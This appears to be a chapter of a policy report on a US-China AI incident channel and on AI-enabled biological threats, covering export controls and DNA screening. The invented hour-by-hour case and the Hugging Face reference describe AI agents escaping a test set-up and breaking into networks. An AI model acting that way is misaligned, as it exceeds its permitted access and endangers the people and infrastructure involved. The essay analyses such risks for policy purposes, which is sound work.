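Bessent gave the fullest official account in a speech on 10 November. Each country would promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own advanced models, according to *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи*, by the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, proposed that they also discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would address the causes of incidents, while the channel deals with incidents only after they happen.

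The arrangement does not restrain either country's AI development and has no means of verification or enforcement, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks, an American security publication. The analysis treats the channel as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control. That is probably why the two governments could agree on it so quickly.

### What to report, and to whom

Neither the US nor China has published a definition of an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was also unclear what kinds of notifications each side would give. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or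 economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

The agents at Hugging Face would have qualified under Triolo's version if the victim had been Chinese. They might not have qualified under Chan's, because a break-in can progress far before it causes serious damage. But a low threshold would also produce many trivial reports, each of which might expose a company's weaknesses to a competitor. With a high threshold, officials would hardly have used the line before they needed it.

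A government also cannot report incidents that its companies have not told it about, so Triolo thinks both countries would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents to domestic authorities. A 2025 California law already requires this of large developers, but they report to the state, not to the federal officials who would presumably operate the channel.

The two governments have not decided who those officials would be. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Bessent and He, who set up the dialogue, deal mainly with economic policy. In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department handles AI along with nuclear weapons, whereas Washington divides the subject among several agencies. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should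 quickly reach both leaders. A technical office could deliver that news quickly only if it had a standing connection to the White House and its Chinese counterpart, and instructions to use it at any hour.

At his meeting with Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the three countries to hold regular high-level exchanges, keep channels open at all levels and establish "crisis communication and prevention mechanisms", according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026). Putin offered to cooperate on AI governance. The leaders' joint declaration promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but did not include the mechanisms Xi proposed.

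A hotline among three powers could help when it is unclear where an intrusion came from. If an AI agent built by an American company entered a Chinese network through a server in Russia, China would want answers from both the American and Russian governments. But a country reporting an intrusion would reveal its weaknesses to two governments instead of one, so the three might share less than any two would.

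### What earlier lines were used for

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The two governments agreed to set up a direct line in June 1963. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages were easier to translate accurately.

The United States used its hotline to Moscow during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, as War on the Rocks recounts. On 8 June 1967 Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and an American carrier sent aircraft towards it. Soviet commanders might have concluded that the United States was entering the war, so President Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over the hotline that the aircraft were going only to investigate. His message revealed little that was secret, and Soviet forces could check it by watching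 the aircraft. The hotline did less to calm the crisis in 1973, and the United States put its forces around the world on higher alert.

In October 2016 Barack Obama used the hotline to warn Putin about cyber interference in the American election. This shows that leaders will use such a line for trouble in computer networks. But Obama was accusing Russia of a deliberate act, which Russia denied, and it is hard to tell what difference his warning made.

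Unlike a hotline, the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 gave American and Soviet captains rules to follow before anyone needed to telephone. Their warships had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding. The two navies agreed not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, adopted signals for announcing manoeuvres, and met every year to review complaints. The rules did not settle disputes over where ships were allowed to go, and in February 1988 two Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

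In 1987 the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and the other in the Soviet defence ministry. These centres mostly carry routine notices, such as announcements of missile tests. Under New START alone, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications before Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Russia said it would still announce missile launches under a 1988 agreement. The centres also took on cyber incidents in 2013, which makes them the nearest model for an AI channel.

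A notice has to reach the people watching the radar, however. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia weeks in advance, but the warning never reached the Russian radar crews. They thought the rocket might be a missile from an American submarine, and officers activated Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before it became clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

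Crisis communication between the United States and China has a worse record. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft, which made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan. For hours, senior Chinese officials did not take the American ambassador's calls. The two defence ministries later set up a direct telephone link. But in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon it accused of spying, the Chinese defence minister refused to speak to his American counterpart, and his ministry said the shooting had not created a proper atmosphere for a conversation.

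Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University attributes such silences to China's decision-making process as well as displeasure. In a passage quoted by The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, she wrote that nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate with the United States until the top leadership has decided on a response, "which may take days if not longer". On her account, better hotline equipment would not help, because the officer who answers is not allowed to say anything before that decision.

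Beijing has shown some signs of wanting to change this. In its account of the leaders' meeting during Trump's visit in May 2026, China called for better use of communication channels, including military ones. But the American defence secretary apparently did not hold a separate meeting with the Chinese defence minister on that trip. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* attributes this to a long-standing American reluctance to treat the minister as the secretary's counterpart. Both countries therefore let rank determine which officials talk to each other.

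### An invented case, hour by hour

Suppose an American company is testing an agent on cybersecurity tasks. Because of a mistake in the set-up, the agent gets onto the internet and enters the network of a Chinese contractor that maintains ground stations for early-warning satellites. That network is connected to China's nuclear command system, or NC3.

| Time | What happens | What Chinese officials know | What American officials know |
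|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The agent enters the contractor's network | Nothing | Nothing |
| 0:40 | It tries stolen passwords on the link to the warning system | Someone is attacking, apparently from the United States | Nothing |
| 1:00 | Chinese technicians cut the link | They have lost some of their warning data | Nothing |
| 1:30 | China asks about the intrusion over the channel | They are waiting for an answer | China has detected an intrusion |
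| 3:00 | The company recognises its agent | They are still waiting | Nobody ordered the intrusion |
| 3:20 | The United States explains and the company stops the agent | The activity ends when the Americans said it would | The agent has stopped |

The victim notices an incident first, so a channel that carried only notices about a government's own models, as Bessent described it, would carry nothing for the first three hours. Even three hours is optimistic, since OpenAI needed a week after the Hugging Face attack ended. So China needs to be able to use the channel to ask a question before the United States has anything to report.

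The most dangerous moment may come at 1:00, when the technicians sensibly cut the link. China can then see less of what is happening in the sky, and its commanders may wonder whether someone blinded them deliberately before a strike. They probably have more time to decide than they would after a missile warning, because an intrusion destroys nothing by itself. How much more depends on whether their other sensors still work.

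Someone then has to make the call at 1:30. If Freeman is right, a Chinese duty officer would need permission from top leaders, so the question might not arrive until Thursday, instead of half an hour later. The American side has a similar problem inside the company, where an engineer who finds the agent has to know which official to wake.

By asking about this particular network, China would also reveal that it had detected the agent there and considered the network important. Chinese officials could hide this by sending a longer list of internet addresses, most of them unrelated to nuclear command. Alternatively, the Americans could list every system the agent had contacted and leave China to work out which ones mattered. The Americans might find it hardest to share how the agent got in. China would need to know this to repair the flaw, but an American intelligence agency might be using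 the same flaw.

The rival must still decide whether to believe the explanation, since an attacker would also call it an accident. Suppose Chinese officers initially see a 20 per cent chance of a deliberate attack. They expect Washington to claim an accident after 90 per cent of accidents and 60 per cent of attacks. Hearing the claim should then lower their estimate only to about 14 per cent.

An explanation that China can check is much more reassuring. The Americans might say that the agent will stop at 3:20, and China could then see whether it did. If it stops, and such a halt would follow 90 per cent of honest claims but only 10 per cent of dishonest ones because an attacker wants to keep its access, the chance of an attack falls to about 2 per cent. The halt is less reassuring if the agent could have left hidden code behind, since an attacker would then lose little by stopping it. If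 a halt would follow 60 per cent of dishonest claims, the chance of an attack would still be 10 per cent. China would also check whether American bombers and submarines were behaving normally, as the Soviet forces could watch the aircraft in 1967.

On the same figures, hearing nothing from Washington would raise the estimate from 20 to 50 per cent. A working channel makes silence informative, which could be dangerous if the silence was only because an official was waiting for permission or a company was still reading its logs.

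### The Brookings-Tsinghua proposals

Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals for such cases shortly before the September summit. Both had taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. According to The Straits Times, they warned that a government might have only minutes to decide whether an AI system's interference with nuclear command was an attack. Neither government has publicly endorsed their ideas.

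Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed explicit red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, along with protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same phrase to justify different degrees of autonomy.

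These red lines rule out only an attack that a machine starts, so a general could still order one. The Stockholm Initiative had asked the nuclear powers not to interfere with each other's command systems at all. Washington and Beijing would find that harder to accept if either wants the option of disabling the other's command network in a war.

Even so, a red line would give engineers a definite task, such as blocking their company's agents from known military addresses and testing whether the block holds. But if an agent got through, an American official who reported the accident would also be admitting that the United States had failed to control its software, and might prefer to say nothing. The Incidents at Sea Agreement handled this problem by making complaints routine between navies, and governments could treat AI incidents similarly if the first few were minor.

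Jiang also proposed a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. He worries that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. Over the hotline, a government could say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last message could be the most useful. In the invented case, an American officer could truthfully say at 1:45 that the United States was investigating, more than an hour before anyone knew the answer, which would give Chinese officers a reason to wait.

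Chan, in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, adds the case of a criminal or terrorist group that attacks one country and makes the attack look like the work of its rival. The accused government is innocent and might not know that an attack has occurred, so it depends on the victim to call. The accused government could then help trace the real source.

### Unanswered calls and false assurances

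Sceptics can cite 2001 and 2023 as evidence that the line will fail when it matters. They can add that governments easily abandon voluntary measures. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. War on the Rocks broadly favours such measures but acknowledges that negotiating them can become an end in itself. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

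A channel can also carry lies, even when the person passing them on believes them. In September 1962 the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, assured Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. Dobrynin had not been told that the missiles were already on their way. The technical staff on an AI channel could likewise sincerely report as an accident something that another part of their government had planned.

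But on 27 October, after American aircraft had photographed the missiles, Robert Kennedy went to Dobrynin again, and they discussed the terms that ended the crisis, including the removal of American missiles from Turkey. The Americans did not need to trust Dobrynin by then, because they could watch the Soviet crews dismantle the missiles. The best reply to the worry about deception is that a channel is most useful for messages a government can check, and that the government should give little weight to assurances it cannot verify.

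Supporters have a weaker reply to the worry about silence, which is that an unanswered call leaves a government no worse off than having no line. That is true only if nobody was relying on an answer. A commander who waits for an explanation before protecting a network loses time. Technicians should therefore cut the link before asking for an explanation, and keep enough independent sensors that losing one does not leave them without data.

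A channel might also help with errors that do not involve the other side's networks. In spring 2026, according to War on the Rocks, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China during the American operation against Iran. No foreign system was involved, so neither country would have had an incident to report to the other. But an officer who doubted such intelligence could use the channel to ask the other side about it, if the question did not reveal too much.

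Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. The operators of the 1963 hotline kept up such a habit by exchanging test messages every hour, day and night, often passages from literature. American and Chinese officials could do the same on their new channel without agreeing on what counts as an incident. If nobody answered during a quiet week, both governments would at least know not to rely on the line in a crisis.

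## Small groups and AI-enabled biological threats

Hotlines connect governments, but in biology the feared attacker may be a small team with no territory and no official who could answer a call. Último Segundo's *Quando doenças são transformadas em armas biológicas* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, warned that AI could increase the danger from existing biological weapons or make new ones easier to develop, including for non-state groups. There is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a weapons project by itself or made a dangerous organism without supervision, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*.

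The tools are also sold commercially, and one lax country can supply everyone. This makes a small group less effective than against nuclear accidents, where even three careful states out of nine reduced the total risk. Countries with most of the market for DNA or laboratory machines may prevent a much smaller share of the danger, depending on how hard it is for an attacker to find a supplier elsewhere.

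A few states can still control some of what an attacker would need: the leading AI models, synthetic DNA, and the dangerous pathogens and specialised equipment that already require an export licence. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the American research organisation RAND warns that no single safeguard can stop someone from using AI to try to develop a weapon, and recommends several layers of them.

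### How much AI helped beginners in a laboratory

The best evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They tried to make a kind of virus used in gene therapy. The trial randomly assigned 77 people to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

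The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

The interval is wide because so few participants succeeded. The researchers had designed the trial assuming success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It therefore does not prove that AI gives beginners no help.

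Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through each task, even when they did not finish. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main measure, but it suggests that these models did not triple a beginner's chances.

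Written tests had suggested a larger effect. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, scored in the 95th percentile of expert virologists on a test of practical virology, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. In the laboratory, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Lack of practical skill was only part of the reason the models helped less than the tests had suggested. Researchers at RAND and SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation, later examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. If bad advice was part of the obstacle, Filippa Lentzos's point about skill acquired through trial and error is less reassuring, because developers can improve advice more easily than they can teach someone to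 handle living cells.

The trial was easier than real life in some ways. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, and participants did the tasks separately without having to combine them into one project. But the models it tested are now more than a year old, and a determined attacker might spend more than eight weeks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI developers, was one of the funders, although Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the design.

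### What developers found in 2026

AI companies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and promise stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "high" if the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. It has treated its leading models as high since July 2025, at first as a precaution because it could not rule out the danger. Anthropic tightened its safeguards for the same reason in May 2025.

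Anthropic went further in June 2026, writing in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". However, it judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was describing a newer model and people with money and expertise, while Hong and colleagues studied beginners, so the two findings are compatible. But the trial may have tested the wrong people. A trained biologist can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, which most of the trial's participants could not do.

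A company's finding about its own model is weaker evidence than an independent trial. Anthropic might play down a danger that would delay a sale, or exaggerate one that makes its product look powerful. Outside tests offer partial support. In April 2026 SecureBio tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biological filters switched off and found that they outscored every expert on its written tests. Their results were also strong, but less conclusive, on tests that required them to carry out tasks. Neither kind of test measures what a person could do in a laboratory with the model's help.

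Misuse is also hard to recognise. According to Último Segundo, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had blocked several attempts by researchers to use Claude in work that might relate to biological weapons. The attempts included funding applications and projects on bird flu variants that might spread more easily among mammals. Anthropic acknowledged that such research can serve medicine as well as weapons.

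### Who belongs to what

No arrangement among states covers every step from an AI model to a weapon, and China belongs to none of the arrangements in the table.

| Arrangement | Members | Notable absentees | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia Group, since 1985 | 42 countries and the European Union | China, Russia | Agrees what to control; each member issues its own export licences |
| Network of AI institutes, since 2024 | Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US | China, India | Compares test methods; cannot stop a release |
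| US-UK testing of models, since 2024 | The UK, the US | All other states | Tests models that companies choose to submit |
| Global Partnership, since 2002 | About 30 countries, led by the G7 | China, Russia | Funds and coordinates security projects |

The table omits screening of DNA orders because states have no joint body for it. Each government makes its own rules, and companies and private organisations do much of the coordinating.

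### Joint tests that left out biology

The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The members have run three joint tests. The first compared methods on general knowledge and language skills, and the second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

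The third and largest exercise, described in the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, dealt with AI agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. The United States was not among the named participants. The organisers were more interested in how to test agents than in how dangerous the agents were. They learned, for example, that when one AI model judges another's behaviour, it disagrees with human judges in roughly a quarter of cases. That finding is useful for designing tests but reveals nothing about biological weapons.

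The members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to good practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), covers automated evaluation of language models. Automated tests measure how well a model answers questions, but the trial by Hong and colleagues showed that good answers may not lead to success in laboratory work. A joint trial with human participants would test whether they do, and ten institutes could recruit far more people than one laboratory did.

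Secrecy may explain why the network has avoided biology. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should be open about their methods but withhold sensitive material, such as test questions on biological weapons. A question that tests a model for dangerous knowledge can itself be dangerous, and each extra member adds a risk of leaks, so even ten members may be too many for work on biology.

Britain and the United States have gone further together. Their institutes signed an agreement in April 2024 and later that year tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the companies released them. The tests covered biology, among other subjects, and the institutes published summaries. This work addressed the right problem, but it depended on the companies' consent, and neither institute could have blocked a release. The American institute, which the Trump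 administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now describes its international role partly as advocating "for U.S. interests" (CAISI 2026).

The British government has also announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million committed by OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. The lab is meant to speed up medical research and prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It is too new to have results, and its funding is so far only promised. Up to two-thirds of that funding would come from the companies whose models the lab will study.

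In October 2023, G7 leaders endorsed a code of conduct for AI developers. Developers who follow it are supposed to examine whether their models make biological weapons easier to obtain. The code is voluntary, and the G7 has no inspectors or penalties to enforce it.

### The American order of June 2026

A government that hosts a developer can do much more by itself. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, days after the models launched. The company could not easily separate users by nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

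Officials cited national security but gave Anthropic no specific details of their concern, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). The order may have had nothing to do with biology, but it shows that a single government can withdraw two of the world's most capable models in one day, a power no group of allies has.

The order covered citizens of allied countries and even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* and SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Read literally, it would have stopped a British official from testing Mythos 5 for biological risks and a British hospital from using it. Allied governments learned that their access to American models depends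 on decisions they have no part in. Some may respond by relying more on open-weight models, which Washington cannot switch off, and this would strengthen the market for the models that are hardest to control.

### What a four-month lead can do

Controls on closed models, which stay on their developers' servers, are useful only while those models are ahead of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

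If a closed model first becomes dangerously good at biology on 1 January, and biology follows the general pattern, an open-weight model would match it around 1 May. Until then, the state that hosts the developer can require filters and identity checks, or withdraw the model. After that, anyone with enough computing power can run an equally capable model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

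Four months is short compared with the time governments need to put defences in place. The new American rules on DNA orders, for example, will take 340 days to come fully into force, nearly three times as long. A government that waits until a closed model is dangerous before building other defences will probably finish after open-weight models have caught up.

The lag is still useful as a warning. Officials who test the best closed models can see roughly what open-weight models will be able to do later in the year. They can warn DNA suppliers or start work on a vaccine before the capability becomes public. Early warning is a stronger reason to cooperate on testing than any hope of keeping the capability secret, but it depends on the host government sharing the results.

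Open-weight models quickly caught up with the models used in the trial. The trial's most capable model on Epoch AI's index was GPT-5, which scored 150 and was available to participants for the last two weeks. By April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that scored 151.6. The scores are uncertain enough that the two models are best regarded as equal. Whatever help participants got from AI is therefore probably available now without any company's permission.

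Several of the strongest open-weight models, including Kimi and Z.ai's GLM series, come from China. The United States and its allies could agree on strict rules for closed models and leave these Chinese models untouched. A group that included China could at least discuss what developers should test before they publish a model's weights. But Chinese companies compete with richer American ones by publishing weights, so Beijing would give up a commercial advantage by restricting releases.

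### Why biology may not follow the average

The four-month figure is an average over many general tests, and the lag differs by field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a four-month-old closed model on narrow cyber tasks but only a seven-month-old one on longer exercises. Biological projects are also long and have many steps, so the lag there might be longer than average too.

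Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private tests and concluded that the public ones underestimate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. This may be because developers tune their models to well-known tests. On that estimate, the real lag would be closer to eight months than four. An open-weight developer can also remove dangerous biology from a model's training data, which would leave its general score almost unchanged.

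The lag may also be shorter, or there may be none, because most specialised biological design tools are already open and there is no closed leader for the rest to catch up with. Few of these tools have safeguards. More companies now offer biological design services through websites without releasing the underlying models, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's survey *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026). Governments could ask these companies to check their customers, but that would not affect the tools already in circulation.

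An attacker also cares whether a model will answer. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 open and closed models with requests they should refuse, and their refusal rates differed by more than 90 percentage points. A model four months behind the best one may be more useful to a criminal if it answers everything and the best one refuses. The relevant comparison is therefore between an open-weight model without safeguards and a closed model with them, which Epoch AI's index does not measure.

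Nobody has published a reliable figure for how far open models lag behind closed ones in biology. Until someone does, it is prudent to assume that controls on closed models provide only months of protection, and that longer protection has to come from the physical steps between a design and a weapon.

### Export controls on pathogens and equipment

The Australia Group has the longest record in this field. Australia convened it after Iraq used chemical weapons in 1984, because inconsistent export controls had helped Iraq obtain what it needed (The Strategist, *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response*, 2025). The group began with 15 members in 1985, and India, the newest member, joined in 2018 (Australia Group, 2025).

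The group's members use shared lists of chemicals, pathogens, toxins and equipment to control exports. A company that wants to export a listed item needs a licence from its own government, which decides for itself whether to grant one. Members tell each other which exports they have refused, and a member should consult before approving a sale that another has turned down. This helps stop a buyer refused in one member country from buying the same item in another, but it doesn't cover suppliers outside the group. The group is informal and has no treaty, court or penalties.

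Many countries outside the Australia Group use its lists in their own laws, and in 2025 Albania and Montenegro became the first countries since Kazakhstan in 2015 to formally commit to its rules (Australia Group, 2026). *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) calls the lists a de facto international standard but reports that the group faces renewed criticism. It is impossible to know how many weapons programmes the group has prevented, because governments that give up for lack of equipment rarely say so.

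The Australia Group has so far announced discussions about AI. Members discussed AI, automation and DNA synthesis at their June 2024 meeting, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Australia Group Updates Export Control Lists, Talks Enforcement* (2024). Two years later in Paris, they discussed AI again and "noted both its benefits and risks", the chair said. The chair also announced updates to the lists but did not specify them. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) reported that members discussed the dangers of emerging technologies at the same meeting, but it did not name a new control on AI either.

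The lists already cover some software. In 2021 the group added programs that design genetic material for the DNA-making machines on its equipment list. Members could extend this approach to the most dangerous biological design tools. But the group's controls exempt what is already in the public domain, so a tool that anyone can download would be exempt. Chat models are also difficult to control, because a foreign user receives only answers and no goods cross a border. Members have stressed the importance of controlling transfers of knowledge as well as goods, but enforcing such controls is much harder than checking a shipment.

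The Global Partnership complements these controls. The G7's predecessor, the G8, created it in 2002 with Russia as a member, at first mainly to secure weapons material left over from the Soviet Union. It now exchanges information and helps countries prevent, detect and respond to chemical and biological threats, for instance by paying for safer laboratories. In June 2026, the Australia Group's members said they wanted closer ties with it. Its most practical contribution may be helping countries detect outbreaks, but it cannot compel a developer or a DNA supplier to do anything.

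### Screening orders for DNA

DNA synthesis is the best point at which to apply controls, because a digital design is harmless until someone makes it physical. The industry acted before governments did. After scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002, private bodies began to develop precautions, and by the mid-2000s they had produced screening software for voluntary use (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*).

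In May 2025, President Trump ordered a replacement for the American framework for screening synthetic DNA orders. It came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after its deadline. Recipients of federal money for life sciences research will have to use certified suppliers when they buy synthetic DNA or the desktop machines that make it. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, those suppliers must screen orders above a minimum length, verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years.

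Before the new US rule on synthetic DNA, the 2024 framework had already made screening a condition of federal funding, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page of the US health department. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of an article in *Science*, nevertheless describes the new rule as the first compulsory one of its kind. Under the new rule, a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, will test the screening systems instead of relying on suppliers to vouch for their own.

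The policy has large gaps. It does not apply to private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money, and a supplier that serves only them has little reason to bear the cost. It also does not cover machines already in use. 王 reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objected that the policy applies only within the United States, and that Drew Endy of Stanford doubted whether the agency would get the money to do the work. Both still think screening is worthwhile, and Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

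American companies want a broader law. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in signing a letter in support of compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Manufacturers that already screen have a commercial motive, since a law would impose the same costs on their competitors. AI companies may also prefer a safeguard that another industry would have to carry out. Two bipartisan bills are pending in Congress.

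*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel screening efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. Britain issued voluntary guidance for companies in 2024. The European Commission has included screening in its proposed biotechnology law, according to the American advocacy group ARI (2026). These governments have not agreed on a common list of dangerous sequences or promised to accept each other's certificates.

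*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a charitable funder that also helped to pay for the uplift trial. The targets are for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and for 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 out of every 100 suppliers worldwide screened, and 90 per cent of those 80 would catch a given dangerous order, then 72 would catch it and 28 would not.

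If the buyer knows which suppliers are careless, the other 72 make no difference. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies that leave outsiders unsure which companies might let an order through. A buyer who has to guess has a 72 per cent chance of being caught on the first order. If the buyer tries three different suppliers, the chance that at least one raises the alarm is about 98 per cent, assuming that their performance is independent. Partial coverage can therefore deter an attacker who doesn't know which suppliers are careless.

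That deterrent depends on what happens after a supplier flags an order. Under the American policy, suppliers report suspicious orders to authorities such as the FBI. A German supplier's refusal would help American investigators only if the two countries shared such reports, and a supplier elsewhere might cancel the order and tell nobody. A small group of states with large DNA industries could help most here by agreeing to pass on warnings quickly. They would not need to harmonise their laws first, but they would have to protect the business secrets of legitimate customers.

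### Whether China would join

Some experts think seeking an agreement with rivals is pointless. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls proposals for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality". His scepticism is reasonable for secret government weapons programmes, since the BWC's members have failed for decades to agree on how to check for them.

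The argument is less convincing for terrorists and criminals, because neither Washington nor Beijing would gain from an epidemic that a private group started. In February 2026, American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue called for cooperation to keep non-state actors from misusing modern biology (NTI, *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation*, 2026). The Chinese partner was the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, which has close ties to the government. INHR/CNAS published recommendations on AI and biology from a separate dialogue, whose experts took part in a personal capacity. On the day Trump received Xi in September, NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* urged the two presidents to begin work on the subject themselves.

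None of these documents commits a government. But the two countries have set up an official dialogue on AI, and screening DNA orders would be an easier subject for it than nuclear command because neither side would have to reveal anything about its armed forces. China has large DNA manufacturers and leading open-weight AI developers, so an understanding with Beijing would cover suppliers that the Australia Group and the network of AI institutes leave out.

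## Whether rules made by a few states spread to others

The gaps in these groups would matter less if states outside them adopted the same rules. Advocates of small groups expect this to happen once a rule has proved workable. Critics expect each set of powers to write rules for its own friends. *Minilateralism and effective multilateralism in the global nuclear order*, a study of nuclear diplomacy from 1970 to 2020, reports that some scholars call small groups a "stepping stone" to wider agreement, while others call them "stumbling blocks". It concludes that the outcome depends largely on whether a group brings its work into the universal institutions and whether outsiders accept it as legitimate.

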